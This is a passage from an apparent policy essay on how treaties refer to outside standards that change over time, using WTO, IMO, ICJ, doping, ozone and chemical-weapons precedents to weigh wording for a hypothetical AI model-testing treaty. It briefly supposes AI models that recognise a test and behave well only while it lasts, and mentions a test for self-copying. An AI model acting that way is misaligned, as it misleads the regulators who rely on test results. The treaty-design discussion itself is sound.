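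Canada replied that "has been adopted" referred to the time at which someone applies the exemption, so the phrase excluded drafts but not later editions. It argued that the participants had changed the Arrangement in 1987, 1991 and 1994, so the drafters must have known that it would change again and could have named the 1992 edition if they had wanted it. The European Communities and the United States, as third parties, also argued that the reference included later editions. The United States argued that the edition in effect on the day a government grants the credit should apply.

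### How the panel read the clause

The WTO panel sided with Canada on which edition applied. It agreed with Brazil that the present perfect refers to a present moment, but took that moment to be when governments consult the agreement, since they need to know their rights and duties then. Nothing in the clause limited it to texts adopted before 1995. Brazil's reading would also have denied the exemption to any state that joined the Arrangement after 1995, which the panel thought the drafters could not have intended.

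The panel gave "successor" its dictionary meaning of something that follows another in function. Both the 1992 and the 1998 editions fitted. Members could not be free to choose between them, because complainants would pick the strictest edition and defendants the most generous. Sensible drafters who meant a particular edition in the middle of the series would have specified it. The panel concluded that the clause referred to the most recent edition the participants had adopted. It found support in an earlier subsidies code from 1979, which had used almost the same words when the Arrangement did not yet have a successor.

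The panel then rejected the charge that this let a minority get round the amendment procedure. It held that the members themselves had given the participants the practical power to change the exemption by agreeing to the clause. Brazil had also objected that foreign governments would be rewriting its domestic law. The panel answered that a treaty binds a state internationally even if the state has not made it part of national law, though whether a constitution permits such a promise is a separate question.

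Brazil's argument from absurdity relied on Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a tribunal use other evidence, such as records of the negotiations, to determine a treaty's meaning if the ordinary reading leads to a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result. The WTO panel admitted that the clause was unusual and that the participants could abuse it to favour themselves. But it also saw why drafters might have wanted it. The participants had more expertise in export credits, and a fixed reference would have frozen the exemption while the Arrangement was still developing. The panel declined to judge whether these reasons were good enough, because that was a matter for negotiators. It added that if the participants abused their power, the other members' recourse would be to renegotiate the clause.

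This precedent is weaker than its detailed reasoning suggests, because the outcome did not depend on that reasoning. The panel had already found that Canada had not proved a breach, since Brazil could run the revised programme without giving aircraft makers a subsidy. It continued its analysis partly to help the WTO's Appellate Body in case of an appeal. It then found that Brazil could also run the programme in line with the 1998 edition, so Brazil won the case despite losing the argument about editions. An earlier panel had called the clause "quite unique", which is another reason for caution.

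The panel chose the latest edition adopted before the time at which the exemption "is considered". That leaves open which edition applies when a government grants a loan under one edition and another government challenges it under the next. The American proposal would have settled this. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a developer finished its tests a week before the standard's author published stricter ones.

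### What Brazil did next

Brazil never got the clause renegotiated, but it joined the group that writes the aircraft rules. In July 2007 Brazil and the Arrangement's participants concluded a separate agreement on credits for civil aircraft, according to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). Its eleven participants decide on all amendments by consensus, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The other participants therefore can no longer change the aircraft rules over Brazil's objection. By 2023 Brazil's export credits strictly followed those rules, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)211* (2023).

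The OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* confirms that the WTO exemption still applies. The participants are still revising the text it depends on. They changed the procedure for rating borrowers in small aircraft deals in November 2025, issued a new edition of the whole Arrangement in January 2026, and changed the formula for minimum fees on aircraft credits from 1 April 2026.

The April change began with Moody's, a private credit rating agency whose data the fee formula uses. Moody's used to measure these data against an interest rate called LIBOR. As LIBOR was ending, Moody's switched to another rate and its figures rose, which would have raised the fees without any government deciding to do so. A state that accepts a dynamic reference may thus also be accepting the dynamic references inside the referenced text. In November 2023 the participants agreed on a temporary correction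 of 0.29 percentage points, which the OECD's *New ASU Text Relating to the Median Credit Spreads (MCS) Provision* (2026) makes permanent. The OECD put the new formula on its website immediately so that non-participants could apply it too, which at least meets Brazil's old complaint about notice.

Governments have also removed such links. A different group of states runs the Arrangement's annex on ships. According to the OECD, the two groups agreed in February 2023 to remove all the annex's cross-references to the main text so that reforms to that text would not automatically affect ships.

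### Duties to follow "generally accepted" rules

The WTO clause offered only an exemption, so a country that disliked the latest edition of the Arrangement could do without the exemption and stop subsidising exports. A treaty on frontier AI would more likely impose a duty, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a better precedent for duties.

Under Article 211 of the convention, each state must make laws on pollution from the ships that fly its flag. Those laws must have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards" established through the competent international organisation or a general diplomatic conference. For shipping, that organisation is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. Article 94 sets a similar duty for safety at sea. The drafters did not specify the title or edition of any rules, so when a stricter IMO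 rule becomes generally accepted, the minimum that a flag state must require rises too.

Lawyers call such provisions rules of reference. These rules differ in scope and legal effect, as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea pointed out in 2024 (quoted in Crosato Neumann, *La incorporación de normas extrínsecas en tratados como técnica jurídica*, 2025). The weaker ones, such as those on pollution from land or through the air, only require states to take international rules "into account" when they make their own.

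It is less clear whether the stronger kind binds a state that belongs to the convention but has rejected a particular IMO rule. A US National Academies report on ships' garbage concludes that it probably does. On this view, parties to the convention must comply with all widely recognised standards, including those in treaties they have not joined. UNCLOS Debate's *Framework of UNCLOS has become binding on even non-signatory states* records a narrower view based on customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. Many provisions of the shipping treaties would then bind states that never signed them, unless those states expressly opted out. The narrowest possible view is that the convention refers only to rules that each state has accepted for itself.

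In its *Written Statement of the International Maritime Organization* (2023), the IMO acknowledged that there are no specific criteria for when a rule becomes generally accepted, though it thought that the participation of its 175 member states helped show acceptance of its own rules. It also argued that the convention's parties had agreed to this way of making rules and so had to give effect to the results. The IMO has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the wording of the convention supports it. A rule can be "generally" accepted without every state accepting it, and the duty would add very little if it covered only rules that a state had already accepted elsewhere.

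Most states can at least take part in writing these rules. Article 197, in the United Nations' *UNCLOS Part XII*, obliges them to cooperate in doing so, and nearly all of the convention's parties are members of the IMO. According to the IMO, ten parties were not members in June 2023, including Chad, Laos and Niue, although Niue had joined the main shipping treaties. AI has no equivalent of the IMO, so if a treaty required states to follow "generally accepted" standards for testing frontier models, the parties would first have to argue about whether any existed.

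### When the clause gives no edition

The phrases "successor undertaking" and "generally accepted" suggested that the rules would change. Suppose the invented treaty on model testing had contained no such phrase and had simply required tests "in accordance with the Model Testing Standard". In March 2028 the Testing Institute publishes the standard's second edition, which drops the chemical weapons test. One government lets its developers stop running the test, and another accuses it of breaking the treaty.

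A tribunal might first have to decide whether the reference creates a duty at all. Crosato Neumann reviews several cases in which states asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to enforce outside rules through a treaty that mentioned them, and the court refused. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, for example, Argentina relied on a treaty that required it and Uruguay to protect their shared river "in accordance with" applicable international agreements. The court held that this wording did not make the duties in those agreements part of the treaty. These were disputes about the court's jurisdiction, where judges are especially careful not to go beyond what states have accepted, so another tribunal might be more willing to treat outside rules as part of a treaty. But Crosato Neumann concludes that a treaty must use extremely clear language to incorporate them.

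If the reference creates a duty, the tribunal would apply Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which requires it to read the clause in good faith, giving the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. This rule does not automatically favour the old edition or the new one.

The government that stopped the tests could cite the ICJ's 2009 judgment in *Navigational Rights*. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" had meant trade in goods in 1858, but the court held that it now also covered carrying tourists. The court presumes that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, they must have known its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty was meant to last for a very long time. Binder adds in *Change and the Law of Treaties*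 that such a reading must still fall within the states' original consent.

The accuser could answer that the Model Testing Standard is the title of a document, not a generic term. Judge Rosalyn Higgins described a generic term as a known legal term whose content the parties expected to change, and denied that "the main channel" of a river was one. Two ICJ judges disagreed on a similar question in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Mohammed Bedjaoui thought that treaties should normally have a "fixed reference" to the law at the time they were concluded, and a "mobile reference" to later law only in exceptional cases. Christopher Weeramantry thought that environmental treaties should be governed by the standards in force when they are applied. *Treaty Interpretation And The Incorporation Of Extraneous Legal Rules* (2006) quotes all three judges.

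Much would then depend on what the parties knew and did. The WTO panel gave weight to the fact that the Arrangement had changed several times before 1995. By the same reasoning, a treaty that named Anthropic's safety policy today would probably refer to its later editions too, because Anthropic is known to revise it. The argument would be weaker for the Testing Institute's standard, which was in its first edition when the drafters referred to it. The treaty's purpose could also count against the second edition, because a government that wanted safer models is unlikely to have meant to let the institute remove a test without replacing it.

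Under Article 31, a tribunal also takes into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. If every government had told its developers to use the second edition and none had protested, that would be good evidence that the reference was dynamic. But the argument could fail if even one government had openly kept to the first edition.

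The ICJ applied this rule in 2014 in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a case Australia brought against Japan. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of whales for scientific research. Australia, supported by New Zealand, relied on resolutions in which the International Whaling Commission had urged members to use non-lethal methods. The court found that the resolutions did not count as an agreement on what the convention meant, because many had passed without the support of all the parties, in particular Japan. Japan still had to give them due regard because it had a duty to cooperate with the commission, and it lost the case for other reasons. Under the same rule, a majority vote at an AI treaty conference cannot settle which edition of a standard applies unless the treaty gives the conference that power.

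Under Article 31, tribunals must also consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties. The law of the sea tribunal relied heavily on this in its 2024 opinion, alongside the convention's own rules of reference, to keep the convention a "living instrument". It used climate treaties and scientific reports to conclude that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of marine pollution. Rioseco (2025), in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law*, criticises the tribunal for not explaining clearly how it used each outside text in its reasoning. A government cannot safely predict which outside texts a tribunal will use. A company's framework or a voluntary standard is not a rule of international law, so this part of Article 31 would not cover it.

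If the tribunal decided that the silent clause meant the first edition, the parties could move to the second only by amending the treaty. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows them to do this by agreement. Article 40 entitles every party to notice of the proposed amendment and a part in the negotiations, but the amendment binds only the parties that join it. These rules apply only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. That exception allows drafters to choose a dynamic reference or let a treaty body approve new editions, but they lose the benefit of it if they leave the matter open.

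### Limits, and whether the consent is real

A state that accepts future editions accepts only those that are still the kind of text the treaty describes. The WTO panel required a successor to take over the earlier undertaking's function, so a document on another subject would not have qualified, whatever its title.

The clause may also bring in only part of the text. The WTO exemption covered the Arrangement's "interest rates provisions", and the WTO panel refused to extend this to all of the Arrangement's terms, as the United States had wanted. But the panel also considered the rules that support the minimum interest rate, such as those on repayment periods and cash deposits, because a government could defeat a minimum rate by allowing a very long repayment period.

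Good faith is a further limit. Binder explains that it requires states to exercise their treaty rights reasonably and not abuse them. A WTO member would therefore have some basis for complaint if the Arrangement's participants rewrote it purely to harm a competitor, because the participants are also WTO members. But a company that writes a referenced text is not a party to the treaty and owes the parties no such duty. The parties could only argue that another government was acting in bad faith by relying on the company's change.

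Even within these limits, a critic can object that consent to unwritten editions is only nominal. The WTO panel's remedy was renegotiation, which would have required Brazil to persuade the states that benefited from the clause. Brazil could also have left the WTO on six months' notice, but hardly any country would give up its trading rights over the rules for aircraft loans. Binder observes that when governments develop climate treaties through annual conferences, responsibility moves from parliaments to the executive. A dynamic reference to a private text moves that responsibility outside government.

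The objection fails as a matter of law, because states often consent to a process without knowing the result. A government that accepts the jurisdiction of the ICJ does not know what the judges will decide, and nobody thinks this makes its acceptance void. The objection is stronger as a reason not to sign, and how strong depends on the text. Members of the IMO can argue and vote before it adopts a shipping rule. Brazil had no vote on the Arrangement in 1998, but it could foresee roughly what the participants would change, and it was free not to use the exemption.

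A state bound to whichever edition of Anthropic's policy is current would have no vote on changes and could avoid new duties only by leaving the treaty. It could expect revisions, but in 2024 it could hardly have predicted that Anthropic would drop its commitment to pause. Its consent would be legally valid, but its parliament would still have good reason to feel cheated.

Brazil was protected from unwelcome changes to the aircraft rules only once it gained a say over them. Governments are unlikely to get a vote on a company's safety policy, but they can use an approved-version reference to keep a vote on whether the treaty follows each new edition.

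## Choosing the wording: fixed edition, latest edition or latest approved edition

Voting on every new edition takes time and requires a treaty body that meets regularly, so a reference to the latest approved edition is not always the best choice. Some texts hardly change, and some changes are too small to justify a meeting. Drafters can also use different kinds of reference for different parts of the same treaty.

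### A fixed edition

A static reference, such as "the Model Testing Standard, edition of 1 March 2027", lets a parliament read the whole obligation before voting on it. It also gives every party the same duty, and an inspector in 2030 knows which text to use.

A fixed edition works especially well for definitions and methods of measurement, because revising them can change which models a treaty covers. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and refers to the latest edition of an outside method for counting those operations. If a new edition excludes some kinds of computation, some models will drop out of the treaty even though the threshold is unchanged.

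A fixed edition becomes outdated, and replacing it requires an amendment, which could take one to three years. An obsolete safety test wastes developers' time. If every new model gets the same result, regulators also learn nothing from the test, but a developer can still present the result as proof of compliance. If the second edition replaces a poor test with a good one, a government that lets its developers switch to the new test is breaking the treaty.

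One warning sign is that developers run a test only because the treaty requires it and use a different one to make their own decisions. Another is that regulators start to overlook missing results. At that point the parties have in effect changed the rule without telling each other what the new rule is.

### The latest edition

With a dynamic reference, such as "in the edition current at the time of the test", the parties don't have to meet to adopt each new edition. If the standard's author discovers that models can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, the corrected test applies everywhere as soon as it is current. Developers also don't have to follow one edition for the treaty and another for everything else.

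The case for referring to the latest edition is strongest when all the parties have a vote in the organisation that writes the standard, or when a bad change could do little harm before they reacted. A form for reporting incidents would be a good candidate, because governments can tolerate an added question.

The risk is greater for a testing duty, because the parties may gain a duty that nobody agreed to or lose one they were relying on. Losses are probably harder to spot, because developers will complain about an expensive new test but have little reason to point out that an old one has disappeared.

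A dynamic reference also needs rules on timing, because a new edition may come out while a developer is testing a model. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, asks that each of its performance standards state when it takes effect and whether it covers existing ships and equipment or only new ones. Revised standards normally take effect at least six months after adoption. An AI treaty could likewise say whether a new edition covers models already in training or on the market, though the delay would probably need to be shorter.

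The parties should worry if governments first hear of changes from the press or start announcing which edition they intend to follow. They should also worry if a series of revisions mostly relaxes the standard, even if each revision looks reasonable by itself.

### The latest approved edition

A reference to "the latest edition that the Conference of the Parties has approved" lets governments accept an author's good changes and refuse bad ones. But new editions often contain both. If the conference rejected the Testing Institute's second edition to keep the chemical weapons test, it would also reject the new test for self-copying. The treaty should therefore allow the conference to approve an edition "in whole or in part". Someone else would then have to publish the combined text, because the institute will not.

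Requiring approval delays the use of new editions. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee met in June 2025 and did not meet again until May 2026. A treaty body with the same calendar would have met only once while Anthropic was issuing its five editions of 2026. The conference also needs staff who can judge a technical text. Without them, it may approve whatever the author sends, and the reference would then work like a dynamic one with a delay.

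The arrangement can also fail in the other direction, if a government blocks an edition to win a concession on something else. The signs are that the approved edition is several versions behind the current one and that a growing number of developers are asking for permission to use the newer text.

For a duty to test frontier models, referring to the latest approved edition is still the best default. Changes made by the standard's author could greatly affect safety, and governments can hardly predict them years ahead.

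### How the IMO words its references

Shipping conventions depend on many codes, standards and guidelines that engineers keep revising. In November 2001, the IMO assembly adopted Resolution A.911(22), which gave IMO committees standard wording for referring to these texts (IMO, 2002). The wording was meant to let readers tell from the sentence itself how much legal force the outside text has.

Some codes are mandatory and have the same legal status as the convention. The convention must name such a code and state that changes to it go through the convention's amendment procedure. According to IMO's *Draft Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 110th Session* (2025), changes to the code for ships carrying liquefied gas were still going through this procedure in June 2025.

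If a mandatory code uses the word "should", the convention must add that its requirements "shall be treated as mandatory". One such line could turn a whole document of advice into duties, which may appeal to AI negotiators. They would need to check every sentence first, because people who write "should" often include steps that some readers cannot take. IMO also prefers its committees to adopt the code's text together with the reference and to keep an authentic copy as the basis for later changes.

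IMO conventions treat performance standards differently. These standards describe what equipment, such as a ship's radio or an oil discharge monitor, must achieve. The conventions use equivalence wording, which requires equipment to meet standards "not inferior to those adopted by the Organization", and identify the standard only in a footnote. Footnotes are not part of a convention's authentic text, so the IMO's Secretariat can update them without an amendment. Governments must still set national standards at least as good as the IMO's.

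IMO tells drafters not to write that equipment "shall comply with the standards adopted by the Organization", because readers might conclude that standards the regulation does not identify are mandatory. States would then seem to have a treaty duty to follow a document cited only in a footnote, which they never accepted as part of the convention and which the Secretariat can edit. With equivalence wording, the treaty duty is to have a good enough national standard, and the footnote identifies the standard to compare it with.

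The distinction matters less in practice than in legal theory. When an IMO committee adopts a stricter performance standard, the minimum rises for all the parties, including any that opposed it. This is in effect a dynamic reference, though the parties can sit on the committee that writes the standard. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), 126 delegations had valid credentials at the May 2026 meeting, where the committee revised its standard for receivers that use BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system.

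Recommendations also belong in footnotes. The regulation might require a national authority to approve equipment "taking into account the recommendations developed by the Organization". IMO warns against the self-contradictory phrase "shall comply with the recommendations".

The IMO's rules on industry standards are the most useful for an AI treaty, because outside bodies write those standards. If an ISO or IEC standard is to be mandatory, the relevant IMO committee must first adopt it in a resolution. The convention then refers to it like any other mandatory text, and changes follow the convention's amendment procedure. The resolution containing these rules gives no reason for this step, but the effect is that ISO can publish a new edition whenever it likes and the parties' duties stay the same until governments act.

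An industry standard can also serve as the benchmark in equivalence wording. The convention then refers to standards "acceptable to the Organization", and the footnote identifies the edition by number or date. When ISO revises the standard, the IMO committee must approve the new edition before the footnote changes, so the Secretariat can edit footnotes but cannot choose a new ISO edition. The IMO has recommended this kind of approved-version reference for a quarter of a century.

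IMO also covers references inside referenced texts. If a mandatory code relies on another document that should also be mandatory, the convention itself must refer to that document. Otherwise, a change in one outside text could take effect unnoticed through another, as happened with the credit data in the aircraft fee formula.

The IMO has since issued separate guidance on drafting amendments to SOLAS, its main convention on safety at sea. The third revision of this guidance, from 2025, still has sections on references to other instruments and on the status of footnotes. The list of circulars that the Maritime Safety Committee approved in May 2026 includes no newer revision, so this one appears to be current.

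A text can move from one level to another. In June 2025 the committee took up performance standards for the ladders and other equipment that harbour pilots use to board ships, together with an amendment to SOLAS that would make the standards mandatory. *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, a summary by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, gives 1 January 2028 as the date when the new requirements on matters such as inspection and maintenance take effect. They will apply to equipment of any age. The committee also approved a circular on voluntary early use of the SOLAS amendments. Two and a half years would be a long wait for an AI test, but developers could start using a new test voluntarily while governments made it mandatory.

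### One duty in six wordings

In the invented treaty on model testing, a few words change what a party must do. Each version of the duty below begins "Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory test every frontier model before release". The second edition adds a test for self-copying and drops the test for chemical weapons. The table shows what each version requires of a party once that edition is current.

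| The sentence continues | Chemical weapons test | Self-copying test |
|---|---|---|
| "in accordance with the Model Testing Standard as in force on 1 March 2027" | Still required | Not required |
| "in accordance with the Model Testing Standard, as amended from time to time" | No longer required | Required |
| "in accordance with the Model Testing Standard or its successor" | Probably no longer required | Probably required |
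| "taking into account the current Model Testing Standard" | The party may drop it | The party must consider it but may decide against it |
| "in accordance with specifications at least equivalent to the current Model Testing Standard" | The party may drop it | Required, unless another test is as good |
| "in accordance with specifications at least equivalent to the edition of the Model Testing Standard that the Conference has approved" | Required, unless another test is as good, until the Conference approves the second edition | Optional until then |

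Following "as in force on" with a calendar date avoids two problems that arise when the date depends on a later event. Suppose governments sign the treaty in June 2027 and it enters into force in April 2028, a month after the second edition. If the drafters wrote "as in force on the date of entry into force of this Agreement", the second edition would apply, although a parliament that voted in 2027 could have read only the first. If they tied the reference to each state's ratification date, states that ratified before the second edition would have different duties from those that ratified after it.

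"As amended" is riskier without "from time to time". A government that disliked the second edition could argue that the phrase covered only amendments made before the treaty was signed, much as Brazil argued about "has been adopted". It could also argue that a complete new edition replaces the standard instead of amending it. Using "as amended or replaced from time to time" would guard against both arguments.

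The phrase "or its successor" helps when the author changes the standard's title or hands the work to another organisation. The panel in *Brazil – Aircraft* asked whether the later text took over the earlier one's function, but that test may not produce a single answer. If the Testing Institute closed and two organisations each published a standard based on its work, each could claim that its own standard was the successor. The drafters should say who decides. They should also avoid using "or" on its own, because a government could claim that it may choose between the old text and the new one. "Or, once the standard has been replaced, its successor" is clumsier but leaves less room for that claim.

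Under the wording "taking into account", a party must still test but has flexibility in the method. A party that considered the self-copying test and rejected it for a serious reason has kept its promise, but a party that never read the standard can easily claim to have done the same. Drafters can make compliance easier to check by requiring each government to publish its reasons for departing from the standard.

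The wording "at least equivalent to" lets a country use its own methods while keeping a minimum for everyone, but it requires some way of comparing methods. Engineers can measure whether one radio performs as well as another. AI tests are harder to compare because their results depend partly on how much time and skill the testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Two governments could therefore use similar tests and disagree about whether they are equivalent.

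The drafters must also decide whether equivalence applies to the standard as a whole or to each risk it covers. If it applies to the whole, a government could skip the test for self-copying and offer stricter tests for hacking instead. For frontier models, "at least equivalent for each risk covered by the standard" is the better wording, with a named body to settle disputes.

### Guidance that can change because it does not bind

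HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is even less binding than a standard that parties agree to "take into account". Users identify risk factors, consult the people affected, assess the possible harm and plan how to reduce it. The method is meant to help governments and companies manage risk in line with the AI convention, but according to the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) it has no legal effect and is not mandatory. A party may use all of it, part of it or something else, provided that it meets its obligations under the convention, including the minimum requirements for risk management in Chapter V.

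The Council of Europe can therefore change HUDERIA without changing any party's obligations. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the general method on 28 November 2024, twelve weeks after the convention opened for signature. On 5 November 2025 the committee adopted a more detailed part, COBRA, which lists risk factors. It left one planned list out of COBRA for the time being, and a different committee was due to add a section on roles and responsibilities in 2026. If HUDERIA were mandatory, new duties and a new author would have raised questions about whether the parties had consented, but because it is not, the changes need no ratification.

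Political approval still took three to four months after the expert committee had adopted each part. The Committee of Ministers, on which member governments sit, approved the two parts on 26 February 2025 and 25 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page. The EU's governments considered COBRA separately between those dates, so governments evidently care what guidance contains even when they are free to ignore it. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025), a note of 12 December, lists the matter as "Approval of a non-binding instrument".

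Leaving the assessment method outside the convention suited the negotiators, because a compulsory method would have made the convention harder to sign. Hoxtell reports that many EU states, including France and Germany, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text that few countries would join. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, also pressed for flexibility.

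The drawback is that a party can ignore HUDERIA without breaking any rule. Another party would also struggle to use it as evidence of what Chapter V requires, because the Council of Europe says it is not meant to help interpret the convention. That could change if all parties began treating the method as the normal way to meet their duties. Until then, two governments can assess the same system by different methods, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the rules.

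That freedom would be too great for a treaty whose parties fear that a foreign developer will skip a dangerous-capability test. Such guidance could still give the instructions for running the test, which may need correcting every few weeks, as long as the treaty itself states which dangers developers must test for.

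## How an update becomes binding without a new ratification

If a treaty lists the dangers that developers must test for, its parties will eventually want to add to the list. Several treaties let such a change bind the parties after a notice period, without a new vote in any parliament. One of them does this for a text that a private body writes.

### The doping list

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation under Swiss law, sets the rules on drugs in sport. Every year it issues a new edition of its Prohibited List of substances and methods that athletes may not use. Annex I of UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005) is a copy of that List, and Article 34 sets out how the parties update the copy.

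WADA tells UNESCO's Director-General what it has changed. The Director-General sends the change to all the parties as a proposed amendment, and they have 45 days to object. The amendment passes unless two thirds of them object. The Director-General then sends a second notice, and 45 days later the amendment takes effect for every party that has not refused it. A party that opts out by refusing keeps the old annex. Canada, for example, has accepted a change to the annexes later than other parties.

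The convention had 192 parties in October 2025, according to Drishti IAS's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2025). Two thirds of 192 is 128, so the change would take effect even if 127 governments objected. Under Article 33, an ordinary amendment to the convention's articles takes effect only after two thirds of the parties have ratified it.

The two waiting periods add up to 90 days, the shortest time from the first notice to a binding change. In practice, the process takes slightly longer. World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List* reports that WADA's executive committee approved the 2026 List on 11 September 2025. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Amendments to Annex I of the International Convention against Doping in Sport* (2025) dates the amendment to 15 November and its entry into force to 1 January 2026, 112 days after WADA's decision. Sports bodies had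 to apply the new List from the same day, so athletes did not face two lists at once.

A small change to the List can greatly affect the people it covers. The 2012 edition did not include meldonium, a heart drug. WADA banned it from January 2016, and the tennis player Maria Sharapova failed a test for it that month. WADA can also relax the List, and Article 34 applies to those changes in the same way. In 2012 an athlete with asthma could inhale up to 36 micrograms of formoterol a day, and by 2025 the limit was 54.

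The List also reaches many European governments through an older treaty, the Council of Europe's 1989 anti-doping convention, whose Monitoring Group has to approve each new edition. According to the Council of Europe's *Anti-Doping Convention, Amendments to the Appendix* (2024), the group approved the 2025 List by written procedure on 18 December 2024, two weeks before it took effect. The Dutch treaty text *Overeenkomst ter bestrijding van doping* records the next approval on 3 December 2025. A reference to an approved version can therefore keep up with a text that changes every year if the treaty body is allowed to vote in writing and the new edition is not controversial. UNESCO's procedure is more reliable when governments are slow to reply, because a change goes through if they don't respond.

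### Why the List binds states and the Code does not

Article 4 makes the annexes, including the List, an integral part of the convention. WADA's main text, the World Anti-Doping Code, contains the general rules on testing, hearings and penalties. The convention reproduces the Code only as an appendix, "for information purposes", and the parties commit only to its principles. The convention defines the Code as the edition of 5 March 2003, which WADA has since replaced several times.

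UNESCO's text does not explain the difference. One reason may be that WADA wrote the Code mainly for sports organisations, and much of it concerns how they discipline athletes, which many governments do not control directly. Governments can support that work in different ways, and Article 5 lets them choose between legislation, regulation, policies and administrative practices. Another may be that the List has to be the same everywhere, because an athlete may train in one country and compete in another. The List is also short enough for a health ministry to check in 45 days.

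The duties that depend on the List are fairly mild, too. Under Article 8, governments restrict the supply of listed substances "where appropriate", and they may not interfere with legitimate uses such as medicine, so an unwelcome addition to the List places little burden on a government. The burden would be much greater if the same procedure were used to update an annex that determined which AI models a company could release.

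An AI treaty could still copy the split between the two texts. In the hypothetical Testing Institute example, the parties could make the institute's list of dangerous capabilities a binding annex and attach its testing manual for information only.

Governments also have more reason to trust WADA than they would have to trust an AI developer. They sit on WADA's board, and the convention supports the principle that they pay half of its core budget. WADA does not compete with those it regulates, but a developer in the same role under a clause like Article 34 could change its rivals' duties unless a two-thirds majority of governments stopped it.

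### Tacit acceptance at sea

SOLAS, the IMO's safety convention, adopted tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent, long before the doping convention did. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed express acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and governments were so slow to give it that the convention fell behind changes in shipbuilding. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* attributes the many updates since then to this procedure.

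The rules are in Article VIII, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces in a schedule. Any party can propose an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee discusses it. Every party may take part, even if it is not an IMO member. The committee adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided at least a third of all parties are present.

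The parties then have two years to object, unless the same majority sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object in that time, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. A few large ship registries, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together account for that much tonnage. Otherwise, the amendment takes effect six months after the period ends.

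The minimum is therefore 18 months from adoption and 24 months from first circulation. The UK government's *TS 7.2020 Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) contains a typical case, changes to the code on life-saving equipment. The waiting period ended on 1 July 2015 and the changes took effect on 1 January 2016.

A government can also opt out of an amendment by maintaining its objection. Other parties then no longer have to accept its ships' certificates on the matters that the amendment covers, and a ship without valid papers will have trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, during which the others must go on accepting its certificates. An AI treaty could make the same distinction. A party that rejected a new safety test would lose the right to have its developers' test results recognised abroad, while a party that only needed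 time to train its inspectors would keep that right.

Tacit acceptance covers only part of SOLAS. Changes to the articles and to the annex's first chapter, on general provisions, still require express acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

### Ozone limits that bind every party

A tighter limit on a dangerous product does less good if some countries can refuse it, because production may move there. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) therefore allows no opt-out when the parties make an "adjustment" under Article 2(9), which changes the limits on producing and consuming substances that the protocol already controls.

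The protocol does not restrict who may propose an adjustment, though in practice parties do. The secretariat must send out the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it, and the parties must base their decision on a scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessment. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. It takes effect for everyone six months after the official notice, unless the decision sets another date. The process takes about a year from circulation of the proposal. A government that voted against the adjustment has to obey it or leave the protocol. National courts may not enforce an adjustment, however, and a US court has refused to enforce another kind of decision by the same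 parties.

These powers are large. In 1987 the industrialised countries agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, with exceptions for essential uses, and no parliament had to ratify the new dates. The parties made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

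The parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot use an adjustment to control a new substance. Under Article 2(10), they must use the ordinary amendment procedure. They brought HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, under the protocol through an amendment adopted in Kigali in October 2016. The United States did not join the amendment until 2022.

### Chemical weapons and the single objection

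The Chemical Weapons Convention treats an addition to its list of chemicals as a technical change, however important the chemical. Under *Article XV Amendments*, any party may propose one. The head of the convention's organisation, the OPCW, has up to 60 days to assess the effects, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has up to 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, the parties have 90 days to object. If none objects, the change passes and normally binds all parties 180 days after the official notice.

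If one party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the full conference, which tries for consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds vote. Parties cannot opt out of an adopted change. An uncontested change takes roughly nine to twelve months, depending on how fast the council works.

The convention excludes some subjects from this quick procedure, including the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of a site in another. Changes to these subjects require a full amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat. Negotiators evidently doubted that limiting the procedure to "technical" changes would protect the most sensitive rules, so they excluded those rules by name.

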